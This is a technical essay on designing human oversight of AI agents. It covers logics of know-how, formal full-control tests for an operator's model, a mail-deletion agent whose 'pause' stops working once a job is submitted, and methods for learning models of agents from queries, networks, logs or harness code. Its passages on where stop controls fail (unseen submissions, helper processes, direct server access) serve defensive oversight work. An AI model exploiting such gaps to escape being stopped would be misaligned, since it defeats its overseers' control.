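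Naumov and Tao's logic for teams uses K for knowledge, S for the existence of a strategy and H for know-how. Slides from a conference tutorial, *2018 KR Tutorial 1* (2018), define both S and H. S requires that the team's actions lead to the goal from the actual state, whatever agents outside the team do. H requires that the same actions lead to the goal from every state the team cannot distinguish from the actual one. One of Naumov and Tao's axioms is ¬H φ → K ¬H φ, where ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". It means that a team that does not know how to reach a goal knows that it does not. Real overseers often fall short of this, because it requires a correct model of the possible states and no mistakes in reasoning about them.

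Their treatment of memory applies directly to shift work. They add an earlier step in which the traveller chooses her own way to one of two places that look alike. If she forgets her choice, she no longer knows which road to take when she arrives. An engineer who started the agent on server A could stop it at once, but the colleague who takes over at noon could not do so without knowing which server she chose. A note naming the server would work as well as the status light, as long as the agent cannot move.

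### How hard it is to find a strategy

For a single intervention carried out now, an overseer can fill in a table like the one for the two servers. With ten interventions and a thousand indistinguishable states, this takes 10,000 checks, which a computer can do easily.

Plans with several steps are much harder. Jamroga and Dix note that if the overseer could see the full state at every moment, the computing time would be proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula. With hidden states and an overseer who chooses only by what she currently sees, the problem is NP-hard, even when she is the only one acting, so no known method solves every case quickly. A program can easily check a given uniform strategy by deleting every transition the strategy would never take and testing whether all remaining paths lead to the goal. But with five choices in each of twenty distinguishable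 situations, there are about 95 trillion strategies to try.

The proof turns a logical puzzle into a game in which a player must make every clause of a formula true by declaring its variables true or false. The same variable may occur in several clauses, and the player cannot tell which clause she is in, so she has to give it the same value everywhere. This makes the problem hard, because a value that helps satisfy one clause may make another harder to satisfy. For the full logic, where formulas may contain negations, the exact complexity class is Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems a computer can solve quickly if it can ask an oracle a limited series of NP questions.

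Memory helps an overseer because she can rule out states using everything she has seen, but it makes the computation harder. For one overseer, a program can track the set of states that fit her whole history and plan over such sets. The number of possible sets roughly doubles with each additional state and exceeds a billion at thirty states, but the program will still finish in principle.

No program can determine in every case whether a team with perfect memory has a strategy that works. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) proves this by constructing games that simulate Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer. A general method for finding strategies would also decide whether any given machine runs forever, which is impossible. Roughly, when members see different things, each has to reason about what the others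 have seen and will do, and no single set of states captures all of that.

The problem becomes solvable when the members' observations form a hierarchy, in which each member sees everything the one below sees, as Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) show in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*. A company could arrange this by giving a shift leader all the operators' screens and each operator the screens of the next one down. According to *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018), bounding the strategies also makes the problem solvable.

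Another option is to approximate. *Agent-based Abstractions* calculates a lower and an upper bound on what agents can achieve. An overseer can stop the agent if the lower bound shows that she can, and she has no strategy for stopping it if even the upper bound shows that she can't. When only the upper bound shows that she can, the result is inconclusive.

A strategy that a computer finds may also be useless to a person. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, start from the premise that people are bad at carrying out complex plans and unlikely to think of them. An overseer with only seconds to act is better off with one rule that works in every state she might face than with a separate rule for each of twenty displays.

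### Which kind of knowledge to demand

Practitioners should require the overseer to know which intervention works whenever she must act before she can learn more or correct a wrong choice. They can check this before the agent starts by listing, for each critical moment, the states that would look the same to the overseer, then searching for one intervention, or one short sequence, that works in all of them. If there is none, the system needs either an indicator that distinguishes the states or a control that works in all of them. The indicator is often better, since a control that works in every state may also stop work unrelated to the problem.

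Knowing that some intervention works is enough if the overseer can find out which one before the deadline. If the employee has ten minutes and an engineer can look up the server in two, the employee doesn't need to know which server it is when she starts the agent. But she must know whom to call, and the engineer must be reachable for as long as the agent runs. Jamroga and Ågotnes can express this stricter requirement, that a manager know how to preserve the overseer's know-how from now on.

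Knowing only that some intervention would work is also enough when wrong attempts are harmless and fast. If the employee had time for two presses, she could press A and then B and stop the agent wherever it was, as long as it could not move between presses. She could still choose the server where the agent usually runs if she had time for only one press and nobody to ask. That may be her best option, but she would be guessing from probabilities, so the company should not record it as a stop control she knows how to use.

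## Testing an overseer's model against the system

An overseer relies on a model of an agent to work out which intervention will stop it. If the model includes a button that doesn't work, or leaves out a state the agent can be in, she can reason carefully and still choose the wrong intervention. If the system is described as a transition system, a program can check whether her model is good enough. It can also check whether any model would be good enough, since in some systems no amount of training would tell the overseer which commands will work.

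### Full control

*A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) describes three kinds of mismatch between a machine and its user's model that Michael Heymann and Asaf Degani wanted to rule out. The machine may be in one mode while the user thinks it is in another, the user may be able to trigger a mode change that the model lacks, or the model may contain an action that the machine does not offer. Heymann and Degani required only that the user could predict the machine's next mode. Combéfis and Pecheur, building on this work, require that the user can predict which commands the machine will accept, whether or not its states are grouped into modes.

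Let Aᶜ(s) be the set of commands that the system accepts from state s, either at once or after some internal actions, and let Aᵒ(s) be the set of observations it can produce from s in the same sense. An overseer's model gives full control if two conditions hold for every trace σ. Whenever σ can take the system to a state s and the model to a state u:

Aᶜ(u) = Aᶜ(s)

Aᵒ(s) ⊆ Aᵒ(u)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The model must therefore allow exactly the commands the system accepts, but it may allow more observations than the system can produce.

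The conditions differ because the overseer chooses the commands, while the system determines the observations. If her model includes a command the system lacks, she may count on an intervention that isn't available, and if it omits a command the system accepts, she will miss one that is. An observation she did not expect can surprise her, but expecting one that never comes usually does no harm. Combéfis concedes that its absence may disturb an operator who is actively waiting for it. This exception matters for oversight because an employee might let the mail agent carry on, expecting it to ask for confirmation before deleting anything. If it never asks, she may wait too long to intervene, even though her model can still give full control.

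Full control is also looser than availability in one respect, since Aᶜ(s) includes commands that the system will accept only after an internal action. Suppose the mail agent refused "pause" until it had connected to the mailbox, and the screen did not show when that happened. A model in which "pause" is possible right after "start" would satisfy the first condition at that point, although the agent would refuse a click made before it connected. Combéfis accepts this, on the understanding that the operator may have to wait. An overseer in a hurry should count only the commands that the system accepts at once. The criterion and proofs below also hold for this stricter version, and the mail agent gets the same verdicts under both.

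### Running the model beside the system

To test a model, a program runs it in parallel with the system and tracks both states as a pair (s, u). Both start in their initial states. A command or observation moves both, while an internal action moves only the system. The program explores every reachable pair and looks for one that violates either condition. The number of pairs is at most the number of system states times the number of model states. If the program explores the pairs nearest the initial pair first, it finds a shortest trace to a violation whenever one exists.

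The gearbox in Combéfis and Pecheur's paper shows how a plausible model fails. The commands are "push up" and "pull down", which move the lever, and the observations are the upshifts and downshifts that the driver hears. A driver who thinks only in levels has a model with three states: low, medium and high. In this model, "push up" can lead from low to either medium or high. If the driver pushes the lever up from first gear of the low level, the transmission goes to medium, but the model may go to high. The lever can move both ways at medium but only down at high, so the commands available in the model would then differ from those available in the transmission, and the model fails.

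A model with five states passes. It keeps medium and high as single states but splits low into three, one for each gear. Pushing the lever up leads to high only from third gear, so third gear needs its own state. First and second gear both lead to medium, but they need separate states because one upshift later the transmission is in second gear in one case and in third in the other. Within medium and high, the gear doesn't affect what the lever will do, so the driver can ignore it.

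The same check works on written instructions. Combéfis turned the cooking instructions for a microwave oven into a transition system and ran it alongside a model of the oven. The first mismatch was that the instructions mentioned opening the door only as a way to stop cooking, but the user could also open it before doing anything else. Further runs showed that the instructions also left out the signal for the end of cooking and the option of pressing "stop" after entering a digit. After he added these, the check found an instruction that was wrong. It required the user to press "start" to continue after opening and closing the door during cooking, but the oven resumed by itself.

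### When no model can pass

The employee's three-state model of the mail agent fails after a single command. After "start", her model allows "pause", but the agent may already have submitted its job and no longer accept it. It would be natural to look for a better model, but there is an exact criterion for whether one exists:

An overseer can have a model that gives full control of a system if and only if, after every trace, all the states the system may be in accept the same commands.

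Combéfis calls a system that meets this criterion full-control deterministic. Such a system can still move unseen between states, or produce different observations from them, as long as all the states it could be in after a given trace accept the same commands.

The criterion is necessary because an overseer has only the trace to go on. Suppose some model gives full control. It must then contain every trace of the system. It contains the empty trace, and whenever it contains a trace σ, it also contains every trace that the system can make by adding one action to σ, because the model allows every command the system accepts and every observation it can produce. Now let s and s′ be two states the system may be in after σ, and let u be a state the model may be in. Full control requires both

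Aᶜ(u) = Aᶜ(s)

Aᶜ(u) = Aᶜ(s′)

so s and s′ accept the same commands.

To show that the criterion is also sufficient, we can build a model that tracks every state the system might be in. Each state of the model is a set of system states. The model starts at the set of states the system may be in before any command or observation. When an action occurs, the model moves to the set of states the system can reach by that action from a state in the current set, with any number of internal actions before or after it. The model allows an action if at least one state in the current set allows it.

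After any trace σ, this model's state is exactly the set of states the system may be in. If the criterion holds, all of those states accept the same commands, so the model allows the right commands whichever one the system is in. The model also allows every observation that any of those states can produce. It therefore gives full control. Combéfis proves this half of the result with the same construction.

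Building the model this way may be slow, because the number of possible sets grows quickly. Checking whether a model exists is much faster. The program runs the system beside a copy of itself and finds every pair of states that the two can reach by the same trace. If the states in each pair accept the same commands, the criterion holds. Otherwise, the program returns a trace after which the overseer cannot know which commands will work. A system with thirty states has at most 900 such pairs, compared with more than a billion possible sets.

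### Two repairs for the mail agent

For the mail agent, the test begins with both copies idle. After "start", each copy may be working or submitted, so one of the pairs is (working, submitted). The working state accepts "pause" but the submitted state accepts no commands, so the agent fails the test. No manual, training or experience could give the employee full control of it. The gearbox passes the test because it has no internal actions and each trace leads to a single state. A driver who learns the five-state model and listens carefully will always know what the lever can do.

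The mail agent fails the test because it can submit its job without the employee seeing it. Training determined when the agent submits, and the timing may be impossible to predict, but it doesn't affect the result.

One repair is to show a notice on the screen when the agent submits its job. The internal action then becomes an observation, and every trace leads to just one state, so the agent passes. The employee needs a model with four states, because idle, working, paused and submitted each accept a different set of commands. Combéfis notes that adding observations can always fix this kind of failure, but that it gives the operator more signals to track.

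The other repair is to make "pause" cancel the job. If clicking it after submission withdraws the job from the server and puts the agent in the paused state, then "pause" is available in both the working and submitted states and has the same result in each. The employee's original three-state model is now enough, so the agent passes again, although she still cannot see when it submits.

If the mail server supports cancellation, this is probably the better repair. A notice only informs the employee that she can no longer stop the job, and she may miss it, though a status that stays on the screen is harder to miss. Combéfis and colleagues extended full control to cover displays by considering each command together with the value displayed when the operator gives it. If the mail agent's screen changed from "working" to "submitted", the agent would pass this test. But the extension assumes that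 the operator reads the display and gives the command in a single step. An employee may read "working", reach for the mouse and click just after the agent has submitted.

### Commands that the system accepts but ignores

Suppose the supplier makes the original agent accept "pause" and "resume" in every state, to avoid refused clicks. The commands do nothing where they would make no sense, so "pause" has no effect after submission. After ⟨start, pause⟩, the agent may be paused, or it may already have submitted its job, in which case the server is still deleting mail. Both states accept only "pause" and "resume". After every other trace, the possible states also accept the same commands as each other, so the agent passes the test.

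Even a model with only two states, idle and running, gives full control of this agent. In the running state, "pause" and "resume" are always possible and never change the model's state. An employee with this model would correctly predict every command the agent accepts but would not know whether the agent had stopped.

Full control is about whether the system accepts a command, so something else has to cover the effect. Combéfis and Pecheur add a mode-preserving condition. Each state s of the system belongs to a mode μ(s), and each state u of the overseer's model has an expected mode μ(u). Whenever a trace can take the system to s and the model to u, the condition requires

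μ(s) = μ(u)

The mail agent's idle and paused states could belong to the mode "halted", and its working and submitted states to the mode "under way". After ⟨start, pause⟩, the agent that ignores "pause" may be in either mode, so no model can satisfy the condition.

The test for pairs of states needs only a small change to cover modes. Combéfis adds an imaginary command to each state, named after the state's mode, which leaves the state as it is. States in different modes then accept different commands, so the program finds them in the same way as before. These are the results for the four versions of the agent:

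| Version of the mail agent | Possible states after ⟨start⟩ | Possible states after ⟨start, pause⟩ | Can a model give full control? | Can a model predict the mode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | working, submitted | paused | No | Yes |
| Notice on submission | working | paused | Yes | Yes |
| "Pause" cancels the job | working, submitted | paused | Yes | Yes |
| "Pause" and "resume" accepted everywhere | working, submitted | paused, submitted | Yes | No |

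The original agent and the one that ignores "pause" each pass one test and fail the other, so the overseer needs both tests. The results also depend on the choice of modes, so someone has to decide beforehand what the overseer needs to know. If the employee must know whether messages are already disappearing, the states "working" and "submitted" need different modes. Making "pause" cancel the job would then no longer be enough, because she could not tell which of these modes the agent was in after "start".

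Combéfis applied the mode test to a model of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine involved in fatal accidents between 1985 and 1987. The modes were the settings of its beam: X-ray, electron or neither. The system failed the test because the machine reset the beam after firing without showing that it had done so. When Combéfis made the reset visible, the 68-state system passed, and the operator needed a model with only 12 states. He then treated the eight seconds that the machine takes to change the beam as an internal action, reasoning that operators did not keep track of them, and the system failed again. If the operator chose X-rays, went back and chose electrons, then went back and chose X-rays again, the beam could end up in either X-ray or electron mode.

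According to Combéfis, this confusion was behind several of the accidents. But researchers built the model long after the accidents, so the result doesn't show that the designers would have found the fault in time. To do so, they would have had to realise that the eight seconds belonged in the model and that operators would not count them.

### Finding the smallest model

If a system passes, the set-tracking construction produces a model that gives full control, but it may be far larger than necessary. People have to learn and remember the model, so Combéfis and Pecheur look for a smaller one by merging system states that the overseer does not need to tell apart. Their method first groups states that accept the same commands. It then splits a group if the same command leads from some of its states to one group and from others to a different group. It applies the same test to observations,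 comparing only the states that can produce them. When no group needs splitting, each group becomes a state of the overseer's model.

For the gearbox, the initial groups are the three levels, which is the model that failed. Pushing the lever up takes the first two low gears to medium and the third to high, so third gear gets its own group. An upshift takes second gear into that new group but leaves first gear in the old one, so first and second gear need separate groups too. No other group needs splitting, which leaves five groups.

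Combéfis and Pecheur also modelled an air conditioner from its user manual. The model had 154 states, which the method reduced to 27. The user could ignore the fan speed, the swing of the air vents and whether the cooling was switching itself on or off. But the user had to know the current temperature setting, because "up" is not available at the highest setting and "down" is not available at the lowest. If the air conditioner accepted those presses and did nothing, a smaller model without temperatures would be enough. The same change hid the problem in the mail agent, but here it is harmless because a user who presses "up" at the highest setting loses nothing.

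The number of states gives a rough idea of how hard a system is to control, and Combéfis suggests using it to compare designs. But it can overstate the difficulty, because people don't learn five temperature settings as five unrelated facts.

### A mistake in the merging method

Combéfis and Pecheur (2009) claim that their relation between states that can be merged is an equivalence, but it is not transitive. An equivalence would require B to match D whenever B matches C and C matches D. A counterexample has three agent states, B, C and D, none of which accepts any command. From B, the notice "finished" leads to a state where only "restore" is available. From D, the same notice leads to a state where only "archive" is available. C never produces the notice, so it matches both B and D, even though B and D do not match each other.

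Under the 2009 definition, two states match if they accept the same commands and agree on the consequences of the observations they share. C shares no observation with B or D, so it matches both. But B and D do not match, because they accept different commands after "finished". Combéfis gives a system with this structure in his 2013 thesis and concludes that matching is not transitive.

The definition of full control and the test for pairs of states are unaffected, because they compare sets of commands, and equality of sets is transitive. The mistake affects the search for the smallest model. C can be merged with B or with D but not with both, so there may be more than one smallest model. A program that merges the wrong pair may produce too large a model, or report that none exists when one does. For some systems, the smallest model cannot be found by dividing the states into separate groups.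 Any grouping that the method completes gives full control, so 27 states are enough for the air conditioner, but the 2009 argument does not prove that it needs that many.

Combéfis and colleagues published a different method in 2011, which uses a learning algorithm to build the overseer's model from a series of guesses. The algorithm classifies traces instead of states. The model must contain every trace of the system, and it must not contain such a trace followed by a command that the system would refuse. It may contain a trace followed by an observation that the system never produces there, whatever comes after. To classify each trace, the algorithm queries a program that uses an existing model of the system. A separate step then looks for the smallest overseer's model consistent with these classifications. In the example, the method leaves open what follows "finished" in state C, so it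 does not have to decide too early whether to group C with B or with D.

The thesis adds a method that sorts all the traces at once, and a version of merging that can try every possible split. Trying every split takes much longer, and even that cannot find the smallest model if no division into groups gives it. The learning method has a weakness too. To save time, Combéfis left out a check that ensures the final search does not exclude any smaller model that would work. He ran all three methods with limits of 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory, without making the merging program try every split. These are some of the times, with a dash where a method gave no result:

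| System | States in the system | States in the overseer's model | Sorting all traces | Merging | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 8 | 5 | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.08 s |
| Video recorder | 3,352 | 2 | 22.6 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Air conditioner, two settings | 13,608 | 222 | – | 2.7 s | – |
| Air conditioner, five settings | 194,400 | 1,080 | – | 49.2 s | – |

The air conditioner has far more states here than in 2009 because Combéfis used a more detailed model. Merging remains the practical choice for large systems, and he reports that, despite its flaw, merging found the smallest model in these cases. Running a model alongside the system to confirm that it gives full control takes little computation, whichever method produced the model.

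### The autopilot study

The largest system Combéfis and his colleagues attempted was the autopilot of a Boeing 777. They used a NASA model that covers much of its behaviour in 38 tables of rules. The full model was too large for their methods, and so was a version cut down to 11 tables, because the number of states multiplies with each variable that can take many values. Combéfis therefore analysed fragments, one of which showed a potential mode confusion.

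A simpler fragment, containing only the knob for selecting the airspeed, shows how much a display can help. The knob is limited to five speeds, from 248 to 252 knots, and the fragment has nine states. If the pilot cannot see the selected speed, they need a model with at least five states, because the knob cannot go beyond either end of the range and the pilot has to keep count. If the speed is displayed, one state is enough, because the pilot only needs to know that the knob can turn up below 252 knots and down above 248. What real pilots know about their autopilots has to be measured separately.

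Cutting a system down to a manageable size can distort the test result in either direction. If the smaller model leaves out values, it may lose behaviour that depends on them, and the test may pass when it should fail. If it treats many values as one, it may gain behaviour that the real system doesn't have, and the test may fail when it should pass. Combéfis left values out to avoid such false alarms.

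For a learned agent, a false alarm is a safer mistake than a false pass. An engineer who doesn't know when the mail agent will submit its job can write a model that lets it submit at any time. Suppose the model has the right commands in each state and includes everything the agent might do by itself. Then, after any trace, the model's possible states include every state the real agent could be in. If all of the model's possible states immediately accept the same commands, so do the real ones. A pass therefore holds for the real agent, even though nobody can predict what the trained part will do. A failure may be a false alarm, because it may come from a step that the real agent never takes.

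### Teaching a model in parts

Full control requires an overseer to know every command the system accepts, which is a lot to ask of someone on their first day. Combéfis describes a weaker variant for users who need only some of a system's functions. The condition on observations stays the same, but the model may leave out commands:

Aᶜ(u) ⊆ Aᶜ(s)

Even the original mail agent has a model that meets this weaker condition. The model contains "start" and "finished" but not "pause" or "resume", so the employee never counts on stopping the agent once it has started. She avoids false confidence but gives up an intervention that sometimes works. The condition is easy to satisfy, since a model with no commands meets it as long as it allows every observation. It is therefore suitable for a stage of training but not as the standard for someone responsible for stopping the agent.

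Maudoux and colleagues have studied how to teach a full-control model in parts. For the mail agent with a notice on submission, the employee could learn "start" in one lesson and "pause" and "resume" in the next. Under the weaker condition, the lesson on "start" must also cover the notice. She can put off learning a command because she chooses whether to give it, but once she starts the agent, the notice will appear whether or not she knows what it means.

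## Obtaining a model of an agent whose behaviour was learned

The test for full control requires a model of the system, and nobody has one for the trained part of the mail agent. Engineers can experiment on the agent, extract a model from its network or its logs, or model only the harness and leave the trained part unspecified.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, showed how to learn an unknown automaton. An automaton here is a transition system in which every sequence of actions leads to exactly one state, and each state either accepts or rejects the sequences that lead to it. Her method, L\*, uses two kinds of question. A membership question is whether the unknown automaton accepts a particular sequence. An equivalence question is whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the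 unknown one. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence the proposed automaton gets wrong.

Suppose an engineer wants to learn which commands the mail agent's harness accepts. To keep things simple, she replaces the trained model with a script that goes on reading messages and never submits a job. A sequence of commands belongs to the target set if the harness accepts every command in it, so she can answer a membership question by restarting the agent and giving the commands. L\* then proceeds as follows:

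1. She asks about the empty sequence and each single command. The empty sequence and "start" get a yes, while "pause" and "resume" get a no.
2. So far she has only one state, for the empty sequence, and its answer is yes. The no after "pause" doesn't match it, so she adds a second state, "refused". Every command after "pause" also gets a no.
3. She draws the first automaton. It accepts "start" any number of times and rejects everything else.
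4. She asks the equivalence question and gets the counterexample ⟨start, pause⟩, which the harness accepts and the automaton rejects. She adds this sequence and its beginning, ⟨start⟩, to her table.
5. She looks for sequences that have had the same answers so far but differ once the same command follows. The empty sequence and ⟨start⟩ both have a yes, but another "start" is possible only after the empty sequence. Adding "pause" separates ⟨start⟩ from ⟨start, pause⟩ in the same way.
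6. She draws the automaton again and asks the equivalence question again. This time the answer is yes.

These are the four states she has found:

| Sequence so far | Accepted? | Accepted with "start" added? | Accepted with "pause" added? | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | no | idle |
| start | yes | no | yes | working |
| start, pause | yes | no | no | paused |
| pause | no | no | no | refused |

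The sequence ⟨start, pause, resume⟩ has the same answers as ⟨start⟩, so "resume" must lead from the paused state back to the working state. The whole table requires answers for 31 sequences.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that L\* always finds the smallest automaton for the target set if all the answers are correct, and that the number of steps grows only polynomially. Angluin also proved that no polynomial-time method can work using only one of the two kinds of question. This is a problem in practice, because nobody can compare an automaton with a real agent on every possible sequence.

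### Replacing the equivalence question with tests

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, replaced the equivalence question with random tests. The engineer draws sequences at random and compares the automaton's verdict with the agent's behaviour. The first disagreement is a counterexample, and if there is none, she accepts the automaton. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives Angluin's number of tests for round i, rounded up to a whole number:

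n(i) = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

Here ε is the error rate the engineer will tolerate, and δ is the risk she accepts that the automaton's error rate exceeds ε. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and i = 1, the formula gives 100 × (ln 20 + ln 2) = 368.9, so the first round needs 369 tests. The second needs 439 and the tenth 993.

The number rises because each new round is another chance to accept a bad automaton. An automaton that is wrong on more than a share ε of the sequences passes a single test with probability below 1 − ε. For all the tests in round i, we have

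(1 − ε)ⁿ⁽ⁱ⁾ ≤ e^(−ε·n(i)) ≤ δ/2ⁱ

Over all rounds, these risks add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ.

In the example, the engineer can therefore be 95% confident, before she draws the tests, that the automaton she ends up with will be wrong on at most 1% of sequences. She can draw the tests from any distribution, meaning how often each sequence comes up, but both figures apply only to that distribution. If she copies ordinary use and only one sequence in 200 contains "pause", the automaton could be wrong about all of those and still meet the 1% target. An engineer who cares about interventions should draw tests in which they are common.

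The tests also take time. If a run takes ten minutes, 369 runs take more than 61 hours. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) rejects L\* for deployed agents because nobody can query an agent in a production system thousands of times. Testing a copy of the agent with a test mailbox avoids the danger to real mail, but the guarantee then covers only test mailboxes.

L\* also assumes that the same question always gets the same answer. This was true of the script but isn't true of the trained model. After ⟨start⟩, the harness may accept "pause" in one run and refuse it in the next because the agent has already submitted its job. The engineer could repeat the question and take the majority answer. But if the agent usually submits late, that answer would be yes, and the automaton would pass the test for full control even though the real agent fails it.

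The engineer should instead treat the disagreement as a finding. If two runs have the same trace but only one accepts "pause", full control is impossible, unless the refusal was only a short delay. She learns this from two runs, without a model of the agent.

### Extracting a model from a network

An engineer with access to the network can use its internal state as well as its outputs. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran L\* on trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and update a list of numbers, the state vector, after each step. They answered membership questions by feeding sequences to the network. For equivalence questions, they divided the possible state vectors into finitely many groups and compared the resulting model with the proposed automaton. Current language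 models are transformers, which do not carry such a state vector from step to step, and newer methods often rely on samples of behaviour instead.

Such methods work well for some agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks on planning tasks where the agent sees only part of the situation, then built a controller from recorded runs. The controller has a few memory nodes, and at each step it uses the current node and observation to choose an action and the next node.

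In tests on single environments, the controllers averaged between 3 and 20 nodes and scored nearly as well as the networks. In a drone task with 520,000 states, the network scored 0.61 and the controllers 0.58. Extraction was less faithful when one controller had to cover a family of environments. In one family, the gap between network and controller grew as the network improved. When Hudák and colleagues removed the memory limit from their extraction network, that network matched the original, so the limit had caused the gap.

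An advantage of these controllers over the networks is that a program can calculate exactly how well they perform in a known environment. But a controller with only three nodes may still be large, because it needs a response for every combination of node and observation, and one of the tasks had 158,000 observations. A controller may also score about as well as the network while making different decisions. A controller for the mail agent could delete the same messages as the network but submit its job three minutes later than the network does, which would mislead an overseer about how long "pause" works.

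### Building a model from logs

Companies that cannot inspect an agent's network may still have logs of its work. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built models of language-model agents from twelve public collections of logs, covering work such as programming, web browsing and customer service. They turned each message or tool call into a label such as "search" or "edit". They merged into one state all the points in the logs that followed the same label, and recorded which labels came next. Finally, they removed any transition that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of its state.

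The models have between 7 and 43 states, and on held-out test runs they could follow at least 99.7% of the steps on average. They are small partly because the method always produces one state per label plus a starting state. Their size therefore reflects how many kinds of step the researchers distinguished, not how simple the agents are.

The models are also better at covering what an agent may do than at predicting what it will do. Cho and colleagues gave them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had it predict the next step. It was right between 45.6% and 81.2% of the time on seven collections of real runs. They also deleted single steps from real runs, and the models rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs. A run that skips a step, such as asking for approval, can therefore look normal.

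For an overseer, the main gap in the logs is the commands that nobody has given. If no employee had ever clicked "pause" while the mail agent was working, the model would have no "pause" in that state, even though the harness would accept it. The engineer can't tell from the logs whether the system refuses a command or nobody has tried it, so he or she has to try the commands deliberately or take them from the harness's code.

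The model also depends on how the agent's actions are labelled. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort a hacking agent's raw commands into categories before building a model of its behaviour. It used 20 runs on each of 12 vulnerable machines. Automatic sorting saves much work, but the categories may not be the ones an overseer needs. A category such as "contacts the mail server" would combine searching for messages with submitting a deletion job, so the model would not distinguish the one step after which "pause" stops working.

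Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, have experts write down yes-or-no conditions that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. Counting the moves between states in recorded runs gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. While the agent works, a monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls too low.

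Given enough runs, the method can guarantee the accuracy of these probabilities, again for the distribution the runs came from. In their driving tests, Wang and Wei used only 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the guarantee requires. At a setting that raised no false alarms, the monitor still gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation. A model can therefore be useful for early warning without being accurate enough to certify that an intervention is available.

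### Modelling only the harness

In the third approach, the engineer writes a transition system for the harness from its code. Rather than predicting what the trained model will do, she allows every reply the harness could receive whenever it waits for the model. In the mail agent's working state, the next step might be a search, a message to read or a deletion job. If this transition system passes a check, the real agent does too, as with the model that lets the agent submit at any time.

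This approach works best if the harness carries out the overseer's commands. Suppose the supplier adds an "end" command, which makes the harness terminate the agent's process without passing anything to the trained model. The harness accepts this command from when the agent starts until its process ends. The overseer therefore knows that "end" is available, even if the model is retrained, and even though she can't tell whether the agent is still working or has submitted its job.

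The engineer can also check her model by experiment. If she again replaces the trained model with a script, she decides when the job goes out, so every question has a definite answer. Each run takes seconds, so hundreds of tests are no longer a burden.

"End" guarantees that the process ends and that the harness starts no further steps for it. It does not cancel a job already on the mail server, and it may not stop helper agents on other machines or a program that the agent scheduled for later. A model of the harness alone would leave out all of these. The engineer should therefore add the mail server's queue to the model and give "deletions under way" its own mode, so that the mode test shows when "end" has stopped the agent but not the deletions.

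She can also move the critical step into the harness. For example, the harness could hold every deletion job for two minutes, show the notice "waiting to submit" and accept "cancel" during that time. The trained model would still determine when the two minutes begin, but not how long they last. This delays each deletion by two minutes, and it works only if every job has to go through the harness. If the agent can run code that uses the access token, it could send a job directly to the server.

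Cho and colleagues found some evidence that the harness shapes an agent's behaviour more than the trained language model does. They built one behavioural model from the combined logs of four language models doing the same customer-service tasks, and it could follow each language model's runs completely. This alone is weak evidence, because the combined logs contained steps from all four. But they also built a separate behavioural model for each language model, and these had nearly the same states and shared most of their transitions.

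The overseer cannot use a harness model to predict how soon the agent will submit its job, but she can estimate this from logs. The two work well together because she can use the harness model to find which commands are available in each state and the logs to estimate how long the agent usually stays there.

### How the models fail

**New inputs.** da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, studied a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. Their first learner used the network's answers only for balanced sequences and produced exactly the two-rule grammar of balanced brackets. A second version also used the answers for unbalanced sequences, and the network accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 that the learner tried. The learner chose many of these by following up earlier acceptances, so the figures don't give an error rate for random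 input. They do show that a model of a network can look perfect because the learner left out the network's answers for other inputs.

An engineer who tests only the command sequences in the mail agent's manual could make the same mistake. She might never click "start" twice, so she wouldn't notice that the second click launches another copy of the agent that "pause" does not stop. Logs have the same gap if users have always followed the manual. A harness model covers every reply from the trained model, but not tools or connections that the engineer left out.

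**Long contexts.** The runs used to build a model usually have a length limit. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues stopped theirs after 20 turns, and Hudák and colleagues typically cut their simulations off at 600 steps. Such runs provide little evidence about what an agent does later on. Suppose the employee tells the mail agent at the start to spare a folder, and hours later the harness summarises the record and drops the instruction. The agent may now delete the folder, but a model whose state depends only on the last step would not show this change. The "end" command still works, because whether it is accepted doesn't depend on what remains in the trained model's context.

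**Model updates.** A guarantee from tests applies only to the version tested. Cho and colleagues used features of their models to predict which runs would fail, and measured how often a failing run got a higher risk score than a successful one. On average this was 88% when they trained and tested the predictor on the same language model, but 79% when they tested it on another. The overall structure of the behaviour was similar across language models, but the warning signs carried over less well. Wang and Wei's monitor would have the same problem after an update, because it collects its runs before deployment and does not revise its probabilities afterwards. After an update, the engineer can use the old automaton as her first guess and repeat the 369 tests. A model of the harness still applies when the trained model is replaced, but not when the harness itself is updated.

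**Rare behaviour.** Cho and colleagues calculate how many independent runs are enough to see every transition at least once:

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ)

Here r is the number of transitions, p is the share of runs in which the rarest one occurs, and δ is the accepted risk of missing any of them. For r = 51, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 693 runs. For p = 0.001, it gives 6,928. With only 20 runs, an engineer has a 36% chance of missing something the agent does in one run out of 20.

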